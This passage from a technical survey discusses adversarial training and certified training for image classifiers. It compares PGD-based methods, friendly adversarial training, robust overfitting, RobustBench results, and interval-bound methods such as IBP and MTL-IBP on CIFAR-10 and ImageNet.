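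A fairer test keeps the same box and uses a stronger attack. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, APGD generally reached higher losses than PGD with a fixed step size. *A2* (2022) replaced ten-step PGD with an attacker that learns how to attack during training. It reports better robustness with several training methods, though clean accuracy fell slightly. With one of these methods, the time per epoch rose from 920 to 970 seconds, a smaller increase than extra PGD steps would have caused.

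Other methods adjust the attack's strength for each image or class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* gives LAS-AT as an example of adjusting it by image and CFA as an example of adjusting it by class. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a LAS-AT network scores 56.26%. A network of the same size trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images, scores 56.17%. LAS-AT's learned attack strategy shows no obvious advantage in these results, though the leaderboard doesn't hold other settings fixed.

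### Weaker attacks on purpose

Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), avoids the worst perturbation. It stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies the image, and allows more extra steps as training goes on. Images that the network easily misclassifies therefore get mild perturbations, while PGD runs all its steps on the others.

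Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, using an 18-layer network and three schedules for allowing the extra steps. They also tried raising ε gradually from zero at the start of training.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Under ten-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Friendly, more steps from epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
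| Friendly, more steps from epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Friendly, more steps from epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| Full PGD, ε rising over the first 10 epochs | 82.64% | 53.65% | 48.44% |

When robustness is measured with ten-step PGD, training with the friendly attack raises clean accuracy by three or four points and lowers robust accuracy by less than one point. The loss in robust accuracy is about two points or more under AutoAttack. That loss may depend on other training choices, however, because RobustBench lists the friendly method's own network at 53.51%, while Pang and colleagues' full PGD training reached 52.19% on a network of that size.

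Wang and colleagues, who introduced the FOSC measure of convergence, argued in 2019 that the attack should converge well late in training, but that well-converged examples are unnecessary early on and may even do harm. In the last row of the table, starting with small perturbations made almost no difference, which suggests that a strong attack isn't essential in the first few epochs. This support is only indirect, because the experiment changed the size of the box and not the quality of the search.

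### Good search and good generalisation

A network can do badly on new images even when training finds nearly the worst perturbation of every training image. This happens in robust overfitting, where accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives a typical case with ten-step PGD training, in which test accuracy under attack began to fall soon after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100.

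The problem is easier to see if we split the loss into parts. Let A be the average loss that the attack finds on the training images, M the true worst-case average on the same images, and T the true worst-case average on new images. Then

$$T=A+(M-A)+(T-M)$$

The first bracket is the search error and the second is the generalisation gap. Suppose A = 0.60, M = 0.65 and T = 1.40. An exact solver would remove the search error of 0.05, but on the same network the generalisation gap of 0.75 would remain. A better search during training would also lead to different weights, which could change the gap but would not necessarily shrink it.

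Other results from Gowal and colleagues suggest that generalisation was the larger problem. With the attack fixed at ten steps, the extra photographs raised accuracy under attack by 7.6 points. Averaging the weights over training raised it by 1.4 points. Doubling training from 200 to 400 epochs lowered it by 0.64 points, even though it doubled the number of attacks run during training. Removing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, lowered it by five points.

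Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could change robust accuracy by more than seven points. This makes it hard to compare training attacks across papers, since the settings can matter more than the attack. They also cite benchmarks in which PGD training with early stopping matched nearly every proposed improvement, including TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises any change in the network's predictions under attack. However, Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES still beat PGD training by 1.1 points when both used early stopping.

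### What the leading networks use

The ten-step attack has changed very little. In 2020, Pang and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 2/255. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses the same number of steps and step size at ε = 8/255, and describes its settings as common. For TRADES, the attack searches for the largest KL divergence instead of the largest cross-entropy.

Robust accuracy has risen considerably since then. The leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench in April 2026 come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which trained on 300 million synthetic images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used up to 50 million. In the table, the numbers in a network's name are its depth and width multiplier, in that order, except in ResNet-18, where 18 is the number of layers. The last column gives the lowest accuracy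 under any attack that RobustBench lists for the network.

| Source of the network | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, one-step training | ResNet-18 | none | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice, Wong and Kolter | 34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
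| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 70-16 | 500,000 real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits* | 82-8 | 300 million synthetic | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits* | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

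The leaderboard doesn't list the attack used in training, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise came from better search. But the largest clear effect in the table is the nine points that Gowal and colleagues gained by adding data to a network of the same size. Of the two networks trained with 300 million images, the larger is two points ahead. In Gowal and colleagues' controlled comparison, increasing the number of attack steps beyond two never brought a gain that large.

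One apparent improvement disappeared under a better attack. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training, raised the leading network's AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%. When the attack used a smooth approximation of the component MeanSparse adds, accuracy was 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, where the original network scored 42.66% and the MeanSparse version scored 44.78% at first but 42.25% under the adapted attack.

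Attacks on ImageNet networks usually search a smaller box, with ε = 4/255. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* cites a 2023 network with 57.70% accuracy under attack at this radius. Extra data explains little of the progress on ImageNet, because 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* (2026) used none. ImageNet already contains over a million training images, 25 times as many as CIFAR-10.

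### Training on an upper bound

Certified training replaces PGD's lower bound on the worst-case loss with an upper bound. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes the whole box of allowed inputs through the network one layer at a time and keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value.

These intervals are quick to compute but often loose. Suppose a network has two input pixels, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and outputs max(0, a + b) + max(0, a − b). Each term can reach 2, so IBP gives an upper bound of 4. But the terms can't both reach 2, because the first requires b = 1 and the second b = −1, and the true maximum is 2. An attack can only find outputs up to this maximum, so it gives a lower bound on it.

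Training on such a loose bound makes a network easy to verify but costs a lot of clean accuracy. Tighter bounds exist, but they tend to produce losses that are harder to minimise. Several recent methods therefore combine the IBP bound with an attack. MTL-IBP, one of the methods in *Expressive Losses*, uses a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

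If the attack finds a loss of 0.9 and IBP gives an upper bound of 3.5, then a weight of α = 0.1 on the bound gives a training loss of 1.16. CC-IBP mixes the score gaps instead of the losses. SABR computes the interval bound over a small box around the attack's output.

The table compares some of these methods with PGD training on CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP combines IBP with a tighter bound, and its row is for a small network on RobustBench. The PGD row is for the network that Gowal and colleagues trained with ten-step PGD.

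| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 68.06% | 56.18% | not listed |
| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 80.09% | 63.78% | not listed |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.94% | 34.97% | not listed |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 53.35% | 35.44% | not listed |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| PGD, ten steps | 8/255 | 84.85% | none | 50.80% |

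At ε = 2/255, adding an attack to IBP training improved both clean and proved accuracy substantially. At 8/255 it mainly helped clean accuracy, which stayed more than 30 points below that of PGD training. (The combined methods' results may be slightly optimistic, because their developers followed the field's usual practice of tuning on the test images.)

The proved figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy and the attacked figures are upper bounds, so comparing MTL-IBP directly with PGD would be misleading. The CROWN-IBP row is more informative because its proved and attacked figures differ by only 0.4 points. PGD training gives far higher accuracy under attack, but on a much larger network and without proof that the images the attack failed on are safe.

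These combined methods can use a very simple attack. Most of the experiments in *Expressive Losses* used a single step from a random start, with a step size large enough to reach the edge of the box. The exception was CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, which used eight steps.

The same paper tested whether a closer estimate of the worst-case loss gives a better network. It trained networks with different values of α, then used branch and bound to estimate the worst-case loss on 100 held-out images, allowing 15 seconds for each wrong class. The best network, meaning the one with the lowest sum of clean loss and estimated worst-case loss, was often not the one whose training loss came closest to the estimate. The best network's training loss was above the estimate at ε = 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

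Only the result at 2/255 is clear evidence against approximating the worst-case loss more closely. Branch and bound gives an upper bound on that loss when it is stopped early, so a training loss above the bound must also be above the true worst case. At 8/255, the bound may have been much too high, so a training loss below it could still have been close to the true worst case.
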